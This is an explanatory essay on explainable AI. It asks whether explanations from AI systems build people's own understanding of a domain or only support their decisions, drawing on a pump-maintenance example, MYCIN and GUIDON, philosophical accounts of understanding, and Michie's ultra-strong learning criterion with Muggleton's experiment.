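# Do explanations from AI systems give people insight, or only support their decisions?

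## What is the difference between an explanation that supports a decision and one that gives insight?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who use them. Many systems that propose diagnoses, loan decisions or repairs now also display a reason for the proposal. That reason supports a decision if it helps a person choose well while the system is present. It gives insight if the person comes to understand why something is true and can then handle new cases without the system. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a person reads an explanation and then does the right thing.

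### Stopping a pump

Suppose a maintenance engineer looks after the water pumps in a factory. A monitoring system displays a recommendation, meaning the answer or action it proposes for one case. It recommends stopping pump 4 because the inlet pressure is low and the vibration is high. The engineer is the operator, the person who has to decide or act on the output.

If an engineer saves a pump by following an AI system's good advice, we learn almost nothing about the explanation, because the engineer could have followed the advice without reading the explanation.

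A week later the system recommends stopping pump 7, again because of low inlet pressure. This time the pressure gauge has failed. The engineer sees that water is flowing normally, hears nothing odd, concludes that the reading must be wrong and leaves the pump running. The explanation was useful because it showed which reading the recommendation was based on, but the engineer caught the mistake because they already knew how a healthy pump behaves.

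Months later, with the system switched off, another pump develops the fault that pump 4 had, and the engineer recognises it unaided. Only this last outcome is evidence of insight into pumps, and it is not conclusive, because the engineer may have known the fault all along or may remember only that those two readings go together.

A slightly different pump would better test whether an engineer has insight. The fault is cavitation. When the pressure at the inlet falls far enough, the water boils there, and the vapour bubbles collapse against the impeller and pit the metal. Hot water boils at a higher pressure than cold water, so a hot-water pump can cavitate at an inlet pressure that would be harmless in a cold line. An engineer who understands this will suspect cavitation in the hot line even when the gauge reads above half a bar, while one who remembers only "below half a bar is bad" will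 not. Philosophers have several accounts of what this kind of understanding is. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning partly by whether it improves what people can do.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) puts the pump outcomes into mathematical form. Let *f* be the function that takes the facts of a case, *X*, to the right answer (does this pump need to stop?), and let *g* be the function that takes them to the system's recommendation. A third function, *z*, marks the system's errors: *z*(*X*) = 1 when *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*), and 0 otherwise. A person has a rough version of each function, and the closer it is to the real one, the better their understanding. An engineer needs a good version of *g* to predict what the system will recommend, of *z* to spot bad advice, and of *f* to judge a pump without the system.

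Their main result is that explanations derived from *g* can improve a person's version of *g*, but cannot improve the person's version of *f* or *z* without assumptions about what the person already knows about the task. The pump example makes this plausible, because "Inlet pressure counted most" is a fact about the AI system. Someone who knows what low inlet pressure does to a pump can judge whether it is a good reason to stop, but someone who doesn't can only accept or reject the explanation as given. In the accompanying experiments, people agreed with the machine more often when the researchers kept them from using their usual intuitions.

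The proof covers a person with fixed beliefs who looks at one case, so it does not rule out learning over months of cases. But it does explain why an accurate explanation can teach a person nothing about pumps. Chen and colleagues also reviewed 32 studies with human participants and found that the most common way to measure understanding of the task was to score the person and the AI together. That score measures decision support, so a person could do very well on it and still not know what to do when the system is down.

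### Models and kinds of explanation

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that turns an input measurement into a prediction. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set from data during an earlier procedure called training. The separate inputs are called features. For the pump, these might be inlet pressure, vibration, bearing temperature and room temperature.

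Some models are transparent, meaning they are simple enough for a person to read how the inputs produce the output. An example is the rule "Stop if inlet pressure is below 0.5 bar and vibration is above 7 millimetres per second." *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers a strict test of transparency, which is that a person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. A model's size matters more than its type under this test. A decision tree (a branching series of yes/no questions) with thousands of branches fails, while a very small neural network might do better.

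Large neural networks are opaque, so a separate method has to explain their output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. Lipton points out that people give post hoc explanations too, since they explain their decisions without reporting on the workings of their own brains. A post hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately represent what the model computed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that no post hoc explanation of an opaque model can be perfectly faithful and complete, because a perfect account would amount to a transparent model and nobody would need the opaque one.

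Explanations also differ in what they contain. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the system's output, such as 0.6 for inlet pressure, 0.3 for vibration, and 0.05 each for bearing temperature and room temperature. These scores are compact, but the operator still has to work out why inlet pressure should matter.

A contrastive explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is the alternative the person has in mind. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to AI, people's explanations always have this form, even when nobody mentions Q. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than letting Michael do it, and each version needs a different answer. An engineer who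 suspects the pump has a worn bearing wants to know why the system points to cavitation instead. A useful reply is that a worn bearing would usually run hot and this one is cool. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, observe that most AI advice comes with "unilateral" explanations, which justify the system's choice without considering what the user was thinking. They propose predicting the choice a person would probably make and explaining how the AI's choice differs from it.

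Finally, a language model can write a free-text explanation in a few sentences of ordinary prose. This is the most flexible kind of explanation and, unlike a list of scores, it can include the physics of boiling water. But the physics may come from textbooks in the model's training data and have no connection with the calculation that led to "stop pump 4". The explanation could therefore teach the reader something true about pumps while misrepresenting how the system reached its recommendation.

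### Understanding the model and understanding the domain

Understanding the model means knowing how the system reaches its outputs, while understanding the domain means knowing how the subject of those outputs, in this case the pump, works.

A new employee might memorise the rule with the two thresholds and predict every alarm correctly without knowing why low pressure at an inlet would cause damage. That employee would understand the model completely, but this understanding will fail on the hot-water line. A mechanic with thirty years' experience, who has no idea how the monitoring software works, understands the domain well enough to diagnose cavitation by its sound, which is like gravel in the pipe.

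Gambhir and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms, using "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to scientific knowledge. Their example is Newton's law of gravity, which is equally easy to read whether the gravitational constant has its true value or the value 1. A reader could follow the version with the wrong value perfectly and still learn something false about the world. They add that people must be able to read a model at least partly before they can explain its scientific content. That seems right for insight drawn from a model, though the mechanic shows that insight can also come from elsewhere. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, follow the philosopher Emily Sullivan in holding that people can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of its computation, provided they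 have evidence that its results describe the phenomenon.

Explanations of AI output mostly describe the model. Afroogh and colleagues write, "By default, XAI explains the model, not the world." Their example is a loan model that uses applicants' age to remove age-related variation from its other inputs. Age then gets a high attribution score although it has no direct relationship with default. A pump system could similarly use room temperature to correct a vibration sensor that drifts in the heat. The score for room temperature would describe the model accurately, but an engineer who took it as a fact about pumps would wrongly conclude that room temperature affects them.

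Understanding the model still has value, and the kind of understanding an operator needs depends on the job. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers want from workplace AI, people who were checking their own expert judgement wanted to know when the output might be unreliable and what alternatives the system had considered. One participant, who used AI to look for bleeds on scans, wanted warnings about things like slice thickness. Less experienced workers wanted fuller reasons that would help them learn to think through a case. Another participant had found the tools too opaque to learn from during training, and started using them only after developing independent judgement by other means. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes operational support for immediate decisions from pedagogical support for building skill.

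### MYCIN and the missing reasons

AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and its explanations did not have the faithfulness problems of modern ones. Under a typical rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's certainty scale, that it is *Neisseria*.

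Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how a physician could question MYCIN. When the program asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then printed its current goal (finding the organism's category), the facts already established and the rule that needed the answer. A second WHY moved up to the next goal. HOW printed the rules or the user's own answers that had led to an earlier conclusion. The explanations were largely MYCIN's rules translated into English, and they were faithful because the program had actually used those rules.

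It seemed natural to teach medical students from the same material. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to do this, and it was running by early 1979. GUIDON took its medical content from MYCIN and added about 200 rules on how to conduct a lesson. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey already doubted whether knowledge organised for performance would suit teaching, and he proved to be right. He explained why in a Stanford report, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), and in a 1983 journal article, which he later reprinted in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

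Clancey's best example is the rule that patients under 8 should not be prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic. MYCIN could state the rule and apply it correctly, but the rule leaves out the reasons for it. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours the permanent teeth. People regard this as a harm, so the physician should choose another drug. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he had known what all the words in the rule meant but still could not understand why it was correct.

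The rule omits these steps because they are the same for every young patient, so a program that only has to reach the right prescription doesn't need them. Experts leave them out too. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't. A student who reasoned from first principles every time would be slow. Omitting the steps makes this rule efficient for supporting decisions but poor for teaching.

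Knowing the reason for a rule matters when a case arises that the rule's author did not anticipate. Clancey (1986) pointed out in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that if tetracycline is the only drug available and the child may die, a physician who knows that the harm is stained teeth can break the rule and knowingly accept that harm.

Something similar has happened with doxycycline, a newer tetracycline that binds less readily to calcium but was still covered by the 1970 warning label for the whole class. According to CDC, the US public health agency, doxycycline is the best treatment for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that kills more than a fifth of untreated patients. In a 2012 survey, 80% of clinicians chose it for suspected cases in patients over the age of 8, but only 35% chose it for younger children. Dentists later examined children's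 teeth without knowing which children had taken doxycycline, and found no difference between those who had and those who hadn't. CDC's *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* now recommends doxycycline at every age.

We can't tell from the survey what the clinicians were thinking, and many of them presumably knew about the teeth, so the example also raises the question of how deep a reason has to go. Knowing that the drug stains teeth is enough to justify breaking the rule for a dying child, but seeing that doxycycline might be an exception also requires knowing about calcium. Clancey thought that such chains of reasons, which soon reach the chemistry of bonds, have no natural stopping point, and that people feel satisfied once an explanation connects with something familiar, even if it is false. For example, medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests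 bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this picture, but it still leads students to the right diagnosis.

MYCIN's rules also did not show what role each condition played. In one GUIDON session, a student suggested *Neisseria* for a 34-year-old patient and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence, although MYCIN contained a rule linking *Neisseria* to ages 15 to 55. Other conditions in that rule had not yet been settled, so MYCIN had drawn no conclusion, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that carried the medical link. In another rule, "older than 17 and an alcoholic", age has no medical role and only stops the program from asking whether a child drinks. Clancey sorted what the rules left implicit into support (why a rule is true), structure (how its concepts are related) and strategy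 (when to think of it). In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger then rebuilt the system with the diagnostic strategy written out separately so that a program could teach it.

Clancey based his argument on a close reading of the rules and on sessions like this one, not on a measurement of what students learned. By 1993 he had revised part of it and no longer saw a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, since the arguments for and against a rule change with circumstances, as they did for doxycycline. In the 1993 *Notes*, he wrote that before building GUIDON he should have given MYCIN to medical students, challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed, and asked them to explain the failures.

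## How does understanding differ from getting the answer right?

People can apply a correct method for years without knowing why it works, and nobody notices until they face a different kind of case. Clancey proposed an exercise for medical students that would have revealed this lack of understanding. Psychologists had already seen the same problem in schoolchildren.

### Wertheimer's parallelogram

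In *Productive Thinking* (1945), Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described visiting a class that was learning to find the area of a parallelogram. The teacher drew one lying on its long side, dropped a perpendicular from each upper corner, extended the base line to meet them, and proved that the area is the base times the height. The pupils then solved several problems correctly.

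Wertheimer then drew a parallelogram standing on its short side. One pupil objected that the class hadn't had that yet. Others dropped their two perpendiculars as usual and were baffled, because the lines no longer fell where they had in the proof. Some correctly wrote that the area was the base times the height, but couldn't show why this was true of this figure. A few turned the paper round and continued with the proof.

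The formula holds because the triangle that sticks out at one end of the parallelogram exactly fills the gap at the other, which leaves a rectangle with the same base and height. Wertheimer also described a child of five and a half who had just learned about rectangles. The child pointed to the two slanted ends as the problem, asked for scissors, cut one end off and fitted it against the other. Someone who understands this can find the area of the parallelogram in any position. These are anecdotes without counts, so we can't tell how common each reaction was. But the pupils who wrote down the formula show that even a correct answer to a changed problem can come from rote learning.

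In his 1976 article *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the mathematician turned psychologist Richard Skemp distinguished relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why, from instrumental understanding, which is having "rules without reasons". A pupil with only instrumental understanding might divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, without knowing why this works. In another of Skemp's examples, a pupil gives the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards as 300 square centimetres, reasoning that areas are always in square centimetres. The teacher can correct this with another rule about units, but the next mistake will need yet another rule. Skemp compared such a pupil to a visitor who has memorised a few routes through a town and is lost after one wrong turn, while someone with a mental map can find another way.

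Skemp acknowledged, though, that rules are quicker to learn and give right answers sooner. He thought a teacher might reasonably choose them if the pupils would only ever need the technique. An operator with forty pumps to watch may likewise need only the technique.

### Being told the reason

The new employee who memorised the pump system's two thresholds has instrumental understanding. Suppose a senior engineer tells the employee that the rule exists because low inlet pressure causes cavitation. The employee believes this, it is true, and the engineer is a reliable source, so the employee now knows why the pump has to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether the employee also understands why.

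Alison Hills thinks a person can know why something is true without understanding why. In her example, someone accepts from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. If a friend then asks about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions, this person may not know what to say. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Hills lists six abilities that go with understanding why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer *p* from *q* and, given *p*, supply *q* as the explanation. They can also do both with a similar pair, *p′* and *q′*.

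In the hot-water line, water at 90 °C boils when the pressure falls to about 0.7 bar, so a reading of 0.7 is dangerous. The employee can repeat the engineer's sentence but still goes by the 0.5 bar threshold, so they leave the pump running. On Hills's account, the employee doesn't yet understand why low pressure is a reason to stop a pump, although the sentence they learned is true.

Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* defends the older view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. An example from Duncan Pritchard, much like the employee's, challenges this view. A family's house burns down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring was the cause. The boy believes it but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand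 why.

Grimm replies that a person can know a cause in two ways. They can accept a true sentence about it, or they can grasp how the effect depends on the cause, and so see how a change in one would or wouldn't change the other. He compares this with arithmetic, where someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293 without seeing that it could not be anything else. Telling them that the sum is necessarily 293 doesn't help, because that is one more sentence to accept on trust. An operator can accept the sentences and scores in an AI system's explanation in the same way.

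Grimm credits the boy with some understanding if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, though he thinks the fire chief understands much more. Most people have a similarly modest understanding of why chopping onions makes their eyes water. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion without them wouldn't. Grimm argues that if we required the chemistry for understanding, someone else could require the physics beneath it, and much of what we ordinarily call understanding would no longer count. Clancey had already encountered the same regress in medicine.

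By Grimm's standard, an employee who thinks through what the engineer said understands pumps a little, while one who can only repeat it may believe only that "whatever the engineer said is true", which is no understanding of pumps. Treating understanding as a matter of degree seems better than a flat yes or no, since people plainly grasp more or less of how a thing works. In practice, it also brings Grimm's view close to Hills's, because a person who can handle more changed cases understands more.

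We have to choose carefully which changed cases to ask about. The employee can correctly say that the alarm would have stayed silent at 0.6 bar, but that is a fact about the alarm. On the cold line, it happens to match a fact about the pump.

Grimm uses "cause" broadly enough to cover any kind of dependence, so his account also applies to the parallelogram, whose area depends on its base and height but isn't physically caused by them. In *Understanding*, Emily Sullivan accepts that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why, but denies that this makes understanding a kind of practical know-how. She thinks ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same cognitive abilities.

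### Useful falsehoods and usable theories

The engineer's reason was true, but Catherine Elgin argues that understanding need not always rest on truths. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) starts from the fact that scientists rely on models they know to be inaccurate. To explain how a drop breaks away from a dripping tap, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The resulting equations explain why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that a full and accurate calculation would hide this pattern, because the details would obscure the fact that gravity makes no difference. She calls such a model a felicitous falsehood because its inaccuracy lets people see the pattern.

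Elgin's *Models in Scientific Understanding* defines understanding a topic as reflectively endorsing an interconnected network of commitments that is "grounded in fact", responds to evidence and enables non-trivial inference. By this definition, an error can be useful without contributing to understanding. The employee's rule is accurate enough for cold water, but it fails the test because it isn't connected to anything else the employee believes about water or metal. The medical students' false picture of bacteria eating glucose is harder to classify because it leads to the right diagnosis. But if that is the only good inference it supports, it is a memory aid, and a student who reasoned further from it would be reasoning from the wrong mechanism.

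Some philosophers accept that inaccurate models can be useful but still think understanding requires truth. Michael Strevens, whose view Elgin discusses, holds that the inaccuracies in a good model are harmless because they concern things that make no difference. Gas molecules aren't perfect spheres, for instance, but their shape doesn't affect the relation between a gas's pressure and volume. *The truth about better understanding?*, a reply to Elgin, defends a strict truth requirement and argues that it can accommodate both false theories and idealised models.

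Two examples suggest that whether a falsehood prevents understanding depends on where it lies. Pritchard points out that if I blame vandals for a fire that faulty wiring started, I don't understand why my house burned down. The philosopher Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that this prevents the engineer from understanding why the bridge fell. Unlike the homeowner, the engineer has the right cause and describes it with a theory that is very nearly accurate for bridges.

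Henk de Regt argues in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how the phenomenon will behave. For him, the crucial condition is therefore that the theory is intelligible to the person using it. One sign of intelligibility is that a scientist can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation.

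By this criterion, even someone who calculates the right answer may be working by rote, which is easy to miss. If we give the employee a formula for the pressure at which water boils, they can use it to get the hot-water line right. But if they can't say, before calculating, whether warming the water makes damage more likely, they are still following a rule, though a better one. An engineer who understands the physics well enough to use it sees that answer at once and calculates only to find out how close the danger is.

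Intelligibility also varies from person to person. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, argue that which theories count as intelligible depends on context and can change over time. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, identifies scientists' skills as the crucial part of that context. The same presumably holds for explanations of AI output. Páez complains that many AI researchers build explanatory models for themselves, although the doctor or parole officer who has to use them will never have a computer scientist's training.

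### Why insight need not be sudden

Psychologists often use the word "insight" more narrowly, for a sudden restructuring of a problem that leads to its solution. Karl Duncker's candle problem is a standard example. A person receives a candle, some matches and a box of drawing pins, and has to fix the candle to a wall. Many people try to pin the candle up or stick it on with melted wax. The solution is to stop seeing the box as a container, pin it to the wall and use it as a shelf.

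In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe studied the suddenness of insight by asking people to rate repeatedly how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until shortly before the answer came. Wertheimer's child with the scissors seems to have had this kind of sudden insight.

However, suddenness would be a poor test of what an operator has learned from an AI system. An engineer may come to understand cavitation gradually and still deal with the hot-water line as well as anyone. Someone else may solve the candle problem suddenly and learn nothing that helps with the next problem. People can also suddenly feel that they understand when their answer is wrong.

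### Accounts of understanding for AI

Páez argues that much of explainable AI research aims too low. He borrows a distinction from psychology between functional and mechanistic understanding. A functional explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that its owner set it to wake her at seven, while a mechanistic explanation is that a circuit closed and powered the buzzer. Functional understanding of an AI model means knowing its purpose and which inputs go with which outputs. Many post hoc methods provide only functional understanding, because they alter an input slightly and record how the output changes without examining the computation in between.

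Páez thinks this amounts to trusting the model like an oracle. Conditions change after training, and someone who knows only which inputs have gone with which outputs can't tell whether the model has found a lasting pattern or one that held only in the training data. And if an unexpected output harms someone, the model's record of accuracy doesn't show who was responsible. He accepts that people choosing a film don't need to know any of this. For more serious decisions, he recommends simpler models that approximate the opaque one, as long as users know where the approximation fails.

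A person might try to understand a model better by changing its inputs and watching what happens. Páez denies that this is real counterfactual reasoning, which he thinks must draw on knowledge of how the model works. Yet earlier in the same article he calls tinkering with a system an obvious source of causal knowledge. Both claims can be right if the difference lies in how much of the system a person can try out. An engineer with sliders for inlet pressure and vibration would soon learn everything there is to know about the two-threshold alarm. With a network that takes thousands of inputs, the same engineer would see only a tiny sample of its behaviour and would have to guess the rest.

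*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Hills's approach and describes understanding in terms of what people can do. It proposes six groups of abilities and illustrates them with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

- Recognising is knowing what an output means, for instance that an applicant called April is in tenth place.
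- Assessing is judging whether an output is adequate, as April would need to do if she suspected discrimination.
- Predicting is anticipating what the system will do with a given application.
- Intervening is changing something to get a desired result. April might rewrite her application, or a developer might alter the system.
- Explaining is giving the causes of an output or describing how the system's parts produce it.
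- Designing is specifying the parts of a system, and how they fit together, so that it meets its requirements.

The list is useful because anyone who calls a system understandable has to specify what its users will be able to do. But the abilities on it concern the AI system, and the pump employee has nearly all of them. The employee can work out which reading would have to change to silence the alarm, explain every alarm in full, and rebuild the system from memory. But they can't assess whether the alarm is right about a particular pump, or choose suitable thresholds for a new one. Speith and colleagues similarly note that someone without domain knowledge may be able to explain an output but not judge whether it was appropriate.

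The mechanic who diagnoses cavitation by ear is the opposite case, someone with a skill who may be unable to put much of it into words. The definition of pragmatic understanding in Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) includes such people. It says that a person understands a system pragmatically if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills. Stuart requires skills because some abilities take no effort. Sharp eyesight lets a person see more detail in an X-ray without thereby understanding more, whereas a radiologist who has learned through practice to find tumours does understand more, even if they can't explain the method. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists who often developed their skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit.

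The employee presumably made an effort to memorise the thresholds, so effort alone doesn't distinguish the employee from the mechanic. Stuart also considers a skill better developed if it still works after more changes in the environment, and the employee's skill fails when the water is hot.

Stuart argues that AI can increase pragmatic understanding, and that a laboratory using AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins, has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. He attributes this understanding to the scientists and their instruments together. That may be a fair description of a laboratory, but the scientists would lose what he calls understanding if AlphaFold went offline. He also says that people who become skilled with a tool primarily understand the tool, and only derivatively the thing they use it on. This claim fits an operator better, because an engineer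 could become very good at working with the monitoring system and learn little about pumps.

### What a person with insight can do

Whatever their definitions, these philosophers would ask the engineer and the employee much the same questions, such as what would happen if something changed. Half closing a valve on the inlet side lowers the pressure at the impeller and makes cavitation worse. Half closing one on the outlet side usually helps, because less water flows through the pump. The employee's rule doesn't mention valves. Páez gives the example of a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. That person knows why the earth is warming, but can't say what an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would do to temperatures.

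A person with insight can also transfer what they learned from one kind of problem to a different kind with the same structure. A ship's propeller has no inlet and no gauge, but the pressure drops on one face of a fast-turning blade, and the water there can also boil and pit the metal. Elgin's account helps explain how people do this. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, but leave out nearly everything else about foxes and rabbits, so Elgin can also apply them to predatory lenders and needy borrowers.

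Spotting exceptions means seeing that a rule doesn't apply to the case at hand, or that there is a good reason to break it. The engineer did this when the gauge on pump 7 failed, and a physician does it when giving tetracycline to a dying child. Hills describes it as drawing relevant distinctions. It is probably the ability an operator needs most while the system is still running, because the system often gives bad advice in cases its designers didn't foresee.

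Being able to explain something is a less dependable sign of understanding. People can parrot an explanation, so Speith and colleagues suggest asking them to reformulate it or to predict what would happen in a range of changed cases. People who explain something poorly may still understand it. Clancey's physicians often couldn't justify their own rules, and the mechanic may be able to say only that the pump sounds wrong. Hills includes explaining in one's own words among her six abilities, but Stuart doesn't require it, so they would judge the mechanic differently.

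Scholars also disagree about whether these abilities constitute understanding or are only evidence of it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that such abilities are more plausibly a consequence of a system's interpretability than interpretability itself, and one could say the same of understanding. A person might grasp how a pump works but lack the language to explain it. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but reply that researchers need something they can observe.

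Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader in a room full of falsified history books who happens to pick up the only accurate one and learns from it why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Kvanvig thinks the reader understands this, even though such a lucky belief isn't knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. An operator could be in the reader's position after getting a correct account of cavitation from a language model that is usually wrong about pumps. That operator would still do as well on the hot-water line as someone who had learned the same thing from a good textbook.

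## How can one test whether an explanation taught a person anything?

An engineer who handles the hot-water line correctly may have learned about cavitation from the monitoring system's explanations, from a colleague, or from an earlier pump failure. We can't tell which by testing that engineer alone. We need to compare people who read the explanation with similar people who saw the same examples but no explanation. Donald Michie built this comparison into a definition of machine learning in 1988.

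### Michie's three criteria

Michie's three criteria are increasingly strict. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach those rules to people, who must then perform better than people who studied only the data.

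Research on proteins has produced examples of weak and strong learning. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that deep neural networks such as AlphaFold 2 often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. AlphaFold therefore meets the weak criterion. In 1990, King and Sternberg used machine learning to produce comprehensible rules for predicting a simpler feature of proteins, their local folds, which meets the strong criterion. Whether either system meets the ultra-strong criterion depends on what biologists can do after studying its output, which cannot be determined by inspecting the program.

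Symbolic output can also be useless for teaching. Early researchers trained decision trees to play chess endgames, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020).

Later papers word the ultra-strong criterion in two ways. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) requires an improvement in "the joint performance", which might include the system's help. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, requires the person's own performance to improve. Only the second wording can test for insight, because a score that includes the system's help measures decision support.

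### The explanatory effect

Muggleton and colleagues took their method from school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about what it states or implies. They defined comprehension as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying something briefly and "without further sight" of it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, write the comparison as:

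*E*ₑₓ(*D*, *H*, *M*(*E*)) = *C*ₑₓ(*D*, *H*, *M*(*E*)) − *C*ₕ(*D*, *H*, *E*)

Applied to the pumps, the symbols mean the following.

- *D* is the true definition of what people are trying to learn, such as the conditions under which a pump cavitates.
- *H* is the group of people, such as newly hired maintenance staff.
- *E* is a set of examples with the right answers, such as records of past pumps.
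- *M* is the learning algorithm, and *M*(*E*) is what it learned from those examples.
- *C*ₕ is people's average accuracy on new cases after they study the examples alone.
- *C*ₑₓ is their average accuracy on new cases after they study an explanation based on *M*(*E*).
- *E*ₑₓ is the explanatory effect, the difference between the two accuracies.

Suppose 30 new employees study some pump records and then judge 60% of new pumps correctly, while 30 others read the system's explanation and judge 75% correctly. The explanatory effect is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The explanation helped if the effect is positive and did harm if it is negative. Two groups seldom score exactly the same, so researchers also need a statistical test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

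The answer key for both groups is *D*, the truth about pumps, not the system's output. Chen and colleagues write *D* as *f* and *M*(*E*) as *g*. The effect therefore measures understanding of the domain, so an explanation that perfectly conveyed a mistaken model would lower people's scores. For this reason, Muggleton and colleagues expect a benefit only where the machine has learned well.

A weakness of the definition is that the new cases are a random sample from the domain. If 95 of a factory's 100 pumps run cold, an employee who has memorised "below half a bar is bad" could score about 95%. A positive effect shows that people learned something they could use on new cases, but those cases may not require knowing why the rule works.

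### An invented chemistry problem

Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All knew some logic and some Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules.

The students had to imagine that they worked in a chemical laboratory. A list of 21 observations showed which substances turned into which others through two reactions, q1 and q2. Ten test results showed that five pairs of substances were "exothermic" and five were not. The students had to work out what made a pair exothermic.

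The researchers used Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, which learns logical rules from examples. It produced four rules. Under one of them, a pair X and Y is exothermic if q1 turns X into some substance Z and q2 turns Z into Y. The other three cover the remaining combinations of q1 and q2, so a pair is exothermic whenever two reactions in a row lead from X to Y. The researchers had disguised a family tree as chemistry. With "father of" and "mother of" in place of the two reactions, the rules define a grandparent.

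Twenty-two of the students, chosen at random, first tried to find the rules themselves. Thirteen wrote an answer, and one got it right. A typical mistake was to give only one of the four combinations. All 22 then took a seven-question test, read Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same form. The other 21 did an unrelated task, to equalise time and effort, then read the rules and took the test once.

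The student who had found the rules scored the maximum of 7 on both tests, and the researchers left that student out of the averages. The other 21 students in the group averaged 1.76 before reading the rules and 5.24 afterwards. The group that received the rules at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

The larger gain, from 1.76 to 5.24, may partly reflect the extra time and practice on similar questions that those students had had by the second test. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem and gives an effect of 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 points out of 7, or about 0.37 as a difference in accuracy. This estimate is slightly too high because the student who found the rules alone was removed from the self-taught group, while the group given the rules at once may have included a similar student who couldn't be identified. Putting the successful student back raises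 the self-taught average to 2.00 and reduces the effect to 2.33 points, which is still large.

The self-taught students also did worse than they would have by guessing. Five of the questions had the options "true", "false" and "don't know", and the other two had four possible answers and "don't know". Someone who guessed every time would get 5 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 3 questions right on average. The self-taught students must often have chosen "don't know" or followed a wrong rule to score lower than that. Reading the rules may have helped partly by making students willing to answer.

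### Could the students have followed the rules mechanically?

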